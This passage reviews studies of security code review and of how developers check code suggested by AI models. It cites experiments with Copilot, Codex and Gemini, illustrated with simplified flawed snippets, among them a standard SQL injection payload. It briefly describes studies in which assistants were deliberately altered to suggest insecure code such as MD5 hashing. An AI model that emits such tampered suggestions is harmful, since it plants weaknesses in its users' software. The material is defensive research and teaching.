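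None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The developers may therefore have differed partly in how readily they reported a suspicion, since reporting more readily raises recall but lowers precision.

Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, cite this experiment to support the view that manual review can be expensive and impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability. As a rough calculation, if each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of finding each of seven vulnerabilities, one reviewer has a 1 in 128 chance of finding all seven, while seven reviewers together have about a 95% chance. If each reviewer's chance of finding each vulnerability is 25%, it takes about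 17 reviewers to reach the same 95%. In practice, even more would be needed because reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### A famous attack and an obscure one

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers find a flaw more easily when they already know the attack. The researchers asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines for a program that manages employees' vacations. They didn't mention security. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two versions, both of which used outside input without checking it.

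One version allowed SQL injection. In simplified form, and in Python, the code was:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employee_id + "'"
```

Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the employee number turns the condition into `id = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every employee. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook attack.

The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so that a negative value benefited the user. This function has the same kind of flaw:

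```python
def take_vacation(employee, days):
    if days > employee.days_left:
        raise ValueError("not enough days left")
    employee.days_left -= days
```

An employee who asks for minus five days passes the check and gains five days. One extra comparison fixes this, and a reviewer can spot the problem without special knowledge of security.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

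| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped, but 60 of the 80 people who had missed their flaw missed it again. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection flaw found it after the warning, compared with 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity. A warning can prompt people to look for an attack they already know, but it gives little help to those who have to think of the attack themselves. However, the experiment used only one flaw of each kind, so other differences between the two pieces of code may have contributed to the gap.

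No group reread the code without a warning, so part of the improvement could have come from the second reading alone. But the code also contained an ordinary functional bug, and nobody who missed it the first time reported it on the second reading. This suggests that the warning changed what people looked for, rather than just making them read more carefully.

About 52% of participants found the functional bug, which is close to the usual rate for such bugs and shows that they were making an effort. Those who found it were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. Eight participants said they had missed the unchecked quantity because they thought the functional bug was the security problem.

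### Asking for a security review

In their 2022 experiment, *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues asked 150 participants for a security review at the start. The code was 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a web service. The researchers told participants to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests, which is roughly the situation of someone reviewing a coding agent's pull request.

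The code had two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the failed query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password (CWE-209, an error message that contains sensitive information). It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old and very fast hash function that specialists have long considered broken (CWE-327, a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm). Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

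The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and was given a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth received the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist. The third group's checklist was general, with 22 items adapted from a list by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The fourth group's had only the seven items relevant to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

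| Group | Reviewers | Found password in log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked for a security review | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking for a security review made detection about three times as probable. The paper's abstract describes the increase in probability as eightfold, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Of the 117 people in the three groups that were asked, 84 (72%) found at least one of the two flaws and 33 found neither, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. In the group that was not asked, eight (24%) found at least one and 25 found neither, for odds of about 0.32 to 1, an eighth as high. The 2021 paper's statement that developers were seven times more likely to find SQL injection than the unchecked quantity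 is also about odds, and there too the ratio of probabilities is about three.

A threefold increase is still very large for an instruction that takes almost no effort to give. The effect may be smaller in daily work, because participants read the instruction once, immediately before a single review, whereas a reviewer who sees it at the top of every pull request may stop noticing it. The experiment also recorded only whether people found the planted flaws. In the 2013 experiment, reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so asking for a security review may well produce more false alarms too.

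Neither checklist produced a significant improvement over just asking reviewers to look for security flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points, but a large gain is unlikely. The researchers wrote the tailored checklist knowing which flaws were in the code, so it should have had an unusually good chance of helping, but more than half of the people who used it missed the password in the log.

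Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. Some said an item made them reread a line they had skimmed. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. A checklist is also of little use to a reviewer who cannot answer its questions. One participant who had a checklist saw the MD5 code and judged MD5 a good choice.

### Why reviewers miss vulnerabilities

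There are three common explanations for why reviewers miss security flaws: they concentrate on whether the code works, they don't know enough about security, or they think security is someone else's job. The experiments provide good evidence for the first, though they can't fully separate it from the third.

The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the people asked for a security review probably knew about as much as the others. The instructions gave a general definition of a vulnerability but didn't mention MD5 or log files. Most of the increase must therefore have come from people who could already find the flaws but had not been looking for them. Participants understated this when they explained why they missed flaws. In the group that heard nothing about security, people who missed MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, yet the request alone roughly tripled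 the share who found it. Some of them might have looked up the algorithm if they had had a reason to, as one participant with a checklist did.

Lack of knowledge probably explains much of what reviewers still missed. About 40% of people asked for a security review missed MD5, and they usually said they hadn't known it was weak. Those who missed the password in the log more often said they had overlooked it. People who took longer were more likely to find the password, but the link between time and finding MD5 was weak and could have been chance. Reading more slowly doesn't teach a reviewer that an algorithm is broken. Only one person found the log flaw without being asked to think about security, and that person worked at a bank that had warned its staff about this mistake.

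The effect of responsibility is harder to measure, because a request for a security review both directs reviewers' attention to security and makes them responsible for it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask all reviewers for a security review and tell only half of them that a specialist would check the code afterwards.

Interviews suggest that responsibility does matter. Braz and Bacchelli interviewed ten professional developers, and seven assumed that another team or another part of the system took care of security. A front-end developer left it to the back end. Another, who wrote mostly internal code, thought about security "for like 3 seconds". These assumptions are risky because security specialists often don't see the code. In the researchers' survey of 182 code reviewers, 47% said their company or project had a dedicated security team, but only 12% said security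 experts reviewed their changes.

The survey also shows that reviewers' accounts of their own habits can be unreliable. When asked an open question about what they focus on in a review, nine of the 182 mentioned security. After the survey brought up vulnerabilities, 111 said they always considered security. A team that asks its reviewers whether they check for vulnerabilities will probably be told that they do.

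Code review can uncover many kinds of security weakness. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. The study doesn't show what share of the weaknesses reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many they missed.

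Such records also can't show how much extra reviewers help. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found initial evidence that code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, identify security issues more often when there are more than two reviewers. According to the 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues, several other studies also found benefits from additional reviewers, but one by Meneely and colleagues, also on Chromium, contradicts them. Teams probably assign more people to risky changes, which have more vulnerabilities to find and more to miss, so a simple comparison could make extra reviewers look more or less helpful than they are.

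### Model-written code

Studies of model-written code confirm that people rarely look for security problems unless asked to. They provide less evidence about the share of flaws reviewers find, because most observe people writing programs with an assistant, and few count how many known flaws people catch, as the review experiments did.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which participants worked with code from an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security issues that the task had not mentioned. One of them noticed a missing access check in code for updating a user's profile. In simplified form, it was:

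```python
def update_profile(request):
    user = find_account(request.form["user_id"])
    user.update(request.form)
```

The program takes the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the login session, so anyone can change another person's profile by sending that person's number. One participant saw the problem immediately. The other successful participant asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it mentioned the risk of attacks that overwhelm a server with requests. So only one of the 14 participants found an unstated flaw by reading the code. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

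*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports similar behaviour among developers using Copilot. Only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

Users outside the laboratory seem to show the same lack of interest. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports 1,214 English-language ChatGPT conversations in which a scanner flagged at least one problem in the code. Only six of the users' follow-up messages in these conversations were about secure coding. Some of the flagged problems may have been false alarms, and users may have checked the code elsewhere, so this count doesn't show how many people reviewed it.

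Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) ran the closest test of a warning's effect in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*. They gave freelance developers a password-storage task and, in three of four conditions, a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to suggest MD5. Security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and published guidelines all improved awareness. But 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted weak code, mistakenly and often confidently believing it was secure. The task differs from reviewing a finished change, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 40% who missed MD5 in the review experiment. In both cases, though, a large minority failed to recognise the flaw after someone had directed their attention to security.

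*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a study of 80 freelancers that again used password storage, found that asking for security still improves the code people produce with assistants. Asking for a security review would probably also help people review an agent's pull request, but the size of the benefit could differ because the change may be longer than 160 lines and the agent can add a confident note that the code is secure.

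### A reading procedure

Reviewers looking for vulnerabilities need to know where to look, so this procedure is based on the flaws that people missed in these studies. None of the studies tested it as a whole, and since checklists added little, reviewers shouldn't expect it to replace knowledge of attacks.

A reviewer can begin by writing down the threat in a sentence or two: who might attack, what they control and what they want. For the registration code, one threat is an employee or intruder who can read the log files and wants users' passwords. Keeping that person in mind helps the reviewer see the danger in a line that logs a failed query, which would otherwise look like a sensible debugging aid. Writing the threat down also exposes assumptions, such as "this code is only for internal use", that someone can then check.

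The next step is to trace everything an outsider can influence, such as form fields, file names, web addresses and the contents of uploaded files, to the places where the program uses it. Wherever this input reaches a query, a command, a file path or a calculation, the reviewer tries a value that an attacker would choose. A quotation mark exposes the SQL injection, and a negative number exposes the vacation flaw. The reviewer also traces secrets to every place they end up. Following the password from the registration form leads to both the log file and MD5.

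The reviewer should then check authorization, which is whether this particular user may do this particular thing. Authentication is separate and establishes who the user is. The University of Illinois' security team discusses its *Cybersecurity, Code Vulnerability Discussion Questions* with developers who request a code review, and the questions include whether authentication and authorization are properly applied to every resource. For each route to the data, the reviewer should be able to point to the line that identifies the user and the line that checks their permission. The profile example has neither line. The routes may include code that the change did not touch, such as an older web address that leads to the same records.

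Finally, the reviewer should look for what is absent, since many vulnerabilities are missing checks. Before reading the code closely, it helps to list what a secure version would need, such as upper and lower limits on a quantity or a salt for each password. Comparing the code with a similar function elsewhere in the project can also reveal a missing check. A reviewer who doesn't know whether an algorithm or library call is safe should look it up or ask a specialist. Vulnerabilities inside third-party libraries may not appear in the change, so they are better left to a scanner.

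For the original `/safedir` function, the threat is someone who chooses the path, may be able to create links inside the directory, and wants to read a file outside it. The reviewer traces the path through `abspath` and `startswith` to `open`, asking at each call what an attacker could still get through. This uncovers both holes, the neighbouring directory and the symbolic link. For the authorization check, the reviewer asks whether every caller should be allowed to read every file in `/safedir`. Even the repaired function has no information about who is calling it, so the reviewer has to look in the code that calls it.

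## Checking code suggestions while programming

Programmers rarely go through a procedure like that for an inline completion. They usually decide within seconds, while thinking about the next line, and sometimes they accept the code first and check it afterwards. The studies that observed this closely mostly used versions of GitHub's Copilot and similar tools from about 2022. Those tools made more mistakes than current ones, so their error rates are outdated, but programmers probably bring the same habits to today's completions.

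### From a glance to a repair

Copilot showed its suggestion in grey when a programmer paused, and the programmer could reject it by typing something else. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people, most of them academics, program with Copilot in four languages. They distinguish two modes of use. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses the suggestion to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses suggestions to find an approach.

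People in acceleration mode compared the suggestion with the code they already had in mind. They looked for the function names and control structures they expected, such as a loop in a certain place. One participant immediately rejected a solution that used a loop because they wanted a recursive one. This comparison is quick, but it can miss a wrong detail in a suggestion that looks like the expected code. In one case, a participant accepted Copilot's suggested call to `handshake()`, then found that no such function existed and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`. The participant normally double-checked such names because a similar one could have fooled them.

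In exploration mode, people checked more carefully. They read the code line by line, ran it, looked up documentation or relied on the compiler to find mistakes. One Rust programmer never ran the code, because a tool in the editor reported type errors as they worked. But type checks can't find every bug. Another Rust programmer accepted code that opened a file as read-only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. This participant couldn't find the cause, spent a long time on an unrelated fix and never finished the task.

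A programmer who notices that a suggestion is wrong must still decide whether to repair it or throw it away. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, gave 24 people, nearly all students, one Python task with Copilot and another with ordinary code completion. Five people failed to finish within 20 minutes with Copilot and two failed without it, a difference that could be chance. Three of the five failures began with incorrect code from Copilot. Those participants saw that the code was wrong but underestimated how long it would take to fix.

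One of them had to collect the links from a web page, and Copilot suggested doing so with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. A simple version shows the difficulty:

```python
links = re.findall(r'<a href="(.*?)"', page)
```

This pattern finds the link in `<a href="/news">` but misses the one in `<a class="menu" href="/news">`. The programmer can extend the pattern to cover the second form, but links on web pages take many other forms. A library that parses HTML handles them all, so it is better to discard the suggestion and use a library. The participant kept trying to fix the pattern until time ran out.

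The researchers also saw eight cases of over-reliance, in which people trusted code they had not properly checked. One participant accepted a suggestion, saying "I guess I will take its word." Another wasn't sure what the code did and planned to work it out later.

### Checks that wait until after acceptance

Programmers put off checking suggestions often enough to distort measurements of how they use these tools. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete a short task with Copilot, then watch a recording of their own screen and label what they had been doing at each point. On average, participants spent 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

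One of the labels was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but with a plan to check it later. There are sensible reasons to do this. Accepted code appears in the editor's usual colours, which makes it easier to read than grey text. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time, and a single line can be impossible to judge alone. For example, it might suggest this line for a class that fits a statistical model:

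```python
self.cost_history = [self.cost()]
```

The class has no `cost` function yet, so the programmer can't tell whether the line is right until Copilot suggests one.

Participants used this label 61 times. After accepting a suggestion they had put off checking, they checked it immediately 53% of the time. They may have checked the others later or not at all. They spent an average of about 3 seconds checking these suggestions before accepting them, or 15 seconds including time after acceptance. Some participants also went back to suggestions they had already checked, 19% of the time.

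Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without a full check, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They may have put off the check when they could already see that the code needed work, so the difference doesn't prove that putting it off caused more bugs. The later check still matters, because a programmer who forgets it skips the suggestions most likely to need changes.

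### Why acceptance is a poor sign of correctness

Participants in this study accepted 34% of suggestions, but that figure doesn't measure how many were correct. People accept some code before checking it, and they also accept code they know is wrong because part of it is useful. One of Barke's participants accepted a 15-line suggestion, kept its branch structure and deleted the code inside each branch. Another accepted 40 lines because they were close enough to modify.

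Rejection is just as hard to interpret. While participants were writing a comment to tell Copilot what they wanted, they accepted only 10.7% of its suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues think people may have wanted to finish the comment in their own words. The programmer who wanted a recursive solution rejected a loop that may well have worked. A company that trains a completion model on acceptances and rejections, as Cursor does, therefore trains it partly on programmers' convenience and taste.

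The researchers recommend a better measure, the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes. This excludes suggestions that people accepted and then soon deleted, but it still counts buggy code as a success if nobody has noticed the bug.

### Short suggestions and long ones

A programmer barely has to stop to compare a suggested line ending with what they were about to type, but a long suggestion interrupts them. One of Barke's participants dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, while others felt compelled to read long suggestions and lost their train of thought. Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study, all citing distraction.

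Long suggestions were more welcome in exploration mode, but there the programmer has no finished version in mind to compare them with, so they have to work out what the code does and whether it is what they need. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, length alone did not explain which checks people put off. Suggestions averaged 76 characters when people put off the check and 69 when they did not. Both are only a line or two of code, so this result doesn't apply to blocks of 40 lines.

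Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, looked at longer blocks of code. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair code that Copilot had written for three small Java projects. They chose prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers. Eye tracking showed that participants often looked back and forth between the code and its comments, which mainly contained the prompts, so they seem to have been checking the code against the request.

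Participants also relied heavily on running the program and reading its output, about three times as often as they used a debugger. Output can mislead a programmer who tries only the example in the request, as with the tuple function earlier. In one project, Copilot had written the example's answers directly into the code. Several participants noticed the odd constants but at first assumed they had a special meaning.

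The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the others, most of whom didn't realise that a model was involved. Participants knew they were supposed to look for bugs, so people who come across a suggestion in the middle of other work would probably do worse. The figures count only bugs that were fixed, and some participants may have found bugs they couldn't fix.

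The 13-point gain is encouraging, because the earlier experiment by Khojah and colleagues showed only that people look longer at code labeled "model-generated". But the groups had just 14 people each, and the result was barely statistically significant. The informed group also tended to use Copilot more during the repairs, which may have helped them.

Extra attention doesn't always improve a reviewer's judgment. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), Yabesi, Amini and colleagues asked 37 students to review six patches to a Java charting library, labeled high or low priority regardless of quality. Students spent an average of 449 seconds on "high priority" patches and 406 on "low priority" ones. They judged 70% of the "high priority" patches correctly and 63% of the "low priority" ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated the "high priority" patches as better code.

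### Showing values beside the code

Making it easier to see what suggested code does can help programmers check it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that runs Python code continuously and shows the value of each variable beside the line that sets it. Eight participants had this display, while another nine had to press a button to run the code and saw only what it printed.

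One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. This function has the same kind of bug as some of the suggestions, and the comments show the values a live display might give for the input `"tagtag"`:

```python
def dominant_bigram(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
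        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    # counts: {'ta': 2, 'ag': 2, 'gt': 1}
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
    # result: 'ta'
```

The result looks plausible because `ta` appears twice. But the counts show that `ag` also appears twice, so the function should have returned `ag`.

All five suggestions offered for this task were wrong. Three of the nine participants without the display submitted an incorrect solution without noticing. One of them had relied on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. Nobody with the display made this mistake, and five of the eight found the problem by looking at the intermediate values.

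The second task was to calculate statistics from a table, and two of its five suggestions were correct. Three people ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked, all of them without the display. All six failures occurred without the display, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant for either task.

The display clearly reduced effort only in the table task, where participants reported less mental demand and frustration. They also spent 14% of their time reading the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group. In the letter-pair task, people who found the bug still had to fix it, and the display did not make the task feel easier. The display also requires code that runs and a suitable input. With `"banana"`, for example, `an` and `na` tie and the function correctly returns `an`, so even a careful look at the values might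 not reveal the bug.

### Highlighting doubtful code

Another approach is to mark the parts of a suggestion that most need checking. A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or symbol, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A code editor can highlight the tokens that had a low probability. But this can flag correct code, such as the name of a new variable, which may be improbable because many other names would also work. It can also miss mistakes to which the model gave a high probability.

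Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To find those tokens, they had six programmers correct each suggestion, then highlighted whatever at least four changed. Thirty other programmers then did three tasks each, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none.

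| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit. The highlights often marked correct code, such as the keyword that begins a function, and one participant ignored them as noise. People who saw the likely edits finished faster than those who saw improbable tokens, and added less code than those who saw no highlights. The differences in tests passed and workload were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either method helps people find more bugs.

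Highlighting likely edits did direct people's attention. Participants changed or removed about 65% of those tokens when the editor highlighted them, compared with 47% when it did not. The highlights could also lead people to neglect the rest of the code. In one task, the only highlight marked an extra zero in the output. Deleting the zero made the code pass the tests but left a bug that affected an unusual input. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted that version, as did two of the 11 with no highlights. Those with the highlight submitted it sooner, which may be a sign of over-reliance, but there were too few people to tell.

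These highlights also had an advantage because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real code editor would have to predict edits to new code from records of past edits. It would learn which mistakes programmers notice, so it might fail to mark the ones they usually overlook.

### When an agent writes whole files

A coding agent puts its code in place before the programmer first reads it, so nearly every check happens afterward. If the programmer never pictured the code, they can't quickly compare it with what they intended. They can still compare it with the request, as Tang's participants did, but they don't necessarily read more closely to compensate. In the 14 coding sessions from 2026 described earlier, only one person found an unstated security flaw by reading the code.

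Because agents can run their own code, the bugs that reach the programmer are less often crashes and more often like the tie between letter pairs, where the program runs and gives a believable but wrong answer. An agent can also print intermediate values, but if it misread the request, it may choose inputs that don't expose the mistake. A programmer can guard against this by working out the right answer for an awkward input, such as a tie, before seeing the code's output.

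## Writing security-sensitive code with an assistant

Programmers who write security-sensitive code with an assistant have to check its suggestions for flaws that may not show when the program runs. The best-known test of how well they do this is a user study by Perry and colleagues, first released in 2022. Its abstract reports that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The evidence that their code was less secure is weaker than the abstract suggests, and later experiments with newer assistants have not reproduced that result. The evidence that developers overrate the security of their code is stronger, but they also do so without an assistant.

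### Five tasks with an early assistant

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people from two large American universities and four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card for up to two hours' work. Recruits had to answer a question about a simple loop to show they could program, but they didn't need to know about security. Some failed the question or quit, which left 47. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to work with the assistant and 14 to work without it. Both groups could search the internet.

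The assistant was OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, an early model for writing code. Participants typed prompts in a separate window and could copy the output into their program. They could also change the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies.

Three of the five tasks were in Python: encrypting and decrypting text, signing a message with a given key, and opening files only inside `/safedir`. The fourth, in JavaScript, was to add a student to a database table, and the fifth, in C, was to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

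Two people graded every answer against definitions written for each task. For the database task, an answer was insecure if it allowed SQL injection. For encryption, an answer was insecure if it used a trivial cipher or an unsafe library, and only partially secure if it did not protect the message against tampering. One participant's encryption code had this second problem. In simplified form, it was:

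```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
ciphertext, tag = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(message)
return cipher.nonce, ciphertext
```

The second line creates a tag that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the message, but the function never returns it. The assistant had left the tag out, so the participant assumed it wasn't needed. The text still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so an ordinary test would not expose the omission.

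### Results by task

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Signing (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| `/safedir` (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Number to text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The remaining answers were partially secure or impossible to grade, for instance because they didn't run.

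The assistant group gave fewer secure answers on every task except the one in C. The researchers used screen recordings to trace the source of each mistake. In the `/safedir` task, 73% of the assistant group mishandled symbolic links with the assistant's involvement, and 15% did so without it.

The evidence of harm is strongest for encryption, where 17 of 33 people with the assistant wrote an insecure answer, compared with two of 14 without it. The signing result depends on only four secure answers, one from the 33 people with the assistant and three from the 14 without it. This difference is statistically significant by the researchers' test (p = 0.039, below the usual limit of 0.05), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07. For the database task, the paper gives the control group's rate of insecure answers as 7% in the text and 21% in the table, and the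 difference between the groups is significant only with the lower figure.

After adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming, the researchers also found that the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks were about half as high with the assistant. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to just over 1, so it narrowly includes no effect (p = 0.056). The assistant had no significant effect on any individual task once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

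### What the confidence ratings show

Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved each task securely, and the average rating was higher in the assistant group on every task. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the assistant is a plausible cause of the difference. Some participants trusted the assistant for reasons that had little to do with security, including one who trusted it because "it used library functions".

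However, the paper reports no significance test for the difference in confidence, and some comparisons involve very few people. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two people in the control group wrote such code.

The ratings also don't show that confidence caused anyone to skip a check. Not knowing that authentication tags matter could lead a participant both to leave one out and to feel confident. Participants rated code they had just written, so the results don't show how well they would have judged the same code as reviewers.

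### Who wrote safer code with the assistant

Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. In the `/safedir` task, those with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. In the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53, but only one person in the assistant group had a fully secure answer.

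People with security experience copied less of the assistant's output than others did on some tasks. They copied 9% compared with 22% in the encryption task, and 7% compared with 25% in the database task. Secure answers also tended to differ from the assistant's output, and 87% of them required significant edits.

Participants also did better when they specified the task, supplied a function's name and inputs, or asked for small helper functions. Those who repeatedly used the assistant's last output as their next prompt often ended up with insecure code. Only 1% of all prompts mentioned security. In the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted the temperature wrote insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The setting itself may have helped, but people who explore a tool's settings may also be better programmers. Because participants chose how to work, none of these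 comparisons shows that a less skilled person would get the same benefit by copying the habit.

### Why experiments in C found less harm

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments that found less harm. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C, some with the help of a less powerful Codex model. The students with the assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In 2024, Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two C tasks, a user sign-in and a more complex task that involved fulfilling transactions. Participants with Copilot wrote more secure code for the complex task, but Copilot had no effect on the simpler one.

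The language and the type of task probably explain much of the disagreement. C was also the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. To encrypt or sign a message, a programmer has to choose a suitable library and use it correctly, and the assistant often suggested libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. Many security flaws in C are mistakes with memory or number sizes, which people often make without an assistant. Only two of the 14 people in the control group wrote fully secure C code, so the assistant could not have made the results much worse.

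Differences between participants explain less, because *Lost at C* used only students and most people in the earlier comparison were also students. Scoring may matter more. Sandoval and colleagues looked for specific weaknesses, while Perry and colleagues graded each answer as a whole and kept unusable answers in the total. In the signing task, 36% of the assistant group's answers could not be graded, compared with 14% of the control group's. Counting these answers lowered the assistant group's share of secure answers, even though an ungradable answer doesn't show that the participant would have made a security mistake.

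The experiments were also small. With groups of 33 and 14, a comparison on a single task can reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. Smaller effects that do reach significance are likely to be overestimated. Asare's study had only 25 participants, so the lack of an effect on its simpler task is weak evidence that Copilot made no difference. All three results are consistent with an early assistant that did moderate harm in Python cryptography and little in C.

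### An assistant that gives insecure advice

Oh and colleagues tested assistants that had been altered to give insecure suggestions. Thirty professional developers completed three programming tasks. According to Yardim and colleagues' summary, developers using a tool that generates code on request were more likely to include insecure code than those using a completion tool or no assistant.

Jost and colleagues report that participants nevertheless trusted completion tools more than code generators. People's stated trust in a type of tool may therefore be a poor guide to what they will accept from it. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 developers and found that they often used such assistants but could overlook the risk of tampering.

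### Experiments with newer assistants

Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers hired through Upwork, a freelancing platform. They assigned 53 to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Google's Gemini, and 53 to use the paid version. Everyone was told to pay attention to security while building user registration, login and a list of links for a small web application in Python. The researchers graded only the 138 working solutions, giving one point for each of five flaws that a solution avoided.

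The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they point towards safer code with the assistant, the opposite of the 2022 result. The table shows how many working solutions had each flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
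| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped most with password storage and SQL injection, which have well-known standard solutions. It made almost no difference to protection against cross-site request forgery, and only four participants reported taking any measures against that attack.

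*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* describes an experiment with 44 professional developers and a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Copilot raised the share of developers who completed the Gmail task from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

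None of the solutions the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could intercept the traffic. Since everyone failed, the experiment can't show whether Copilot makes a fully secure solution more likely. Individual mistakes were about equally common in both conditions. In the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without used an outdated security protocol or failed to specify a version.

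Confidence was also similar with and without the assistant. Participants agreed that they had solved the task securely in about 70% of cases in both conditions. In the Gemini experiment, they rated the security of their own solutions at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with the free version and 5.5 with the paid one. The average solution avoided only about two of the five flaws. Participants were therefore far too confident, but these experiments give little reason to think that assistants cause most of that overconfidence.

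Comparisons of developers working with and without AI are becoming harder to run because developers are used to having an assistant. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people from the group without AI because they had used it anyway. In a pilot study, one developer withdrew after learning that AI wasn't allowed.

### Do developers check as much as they think?

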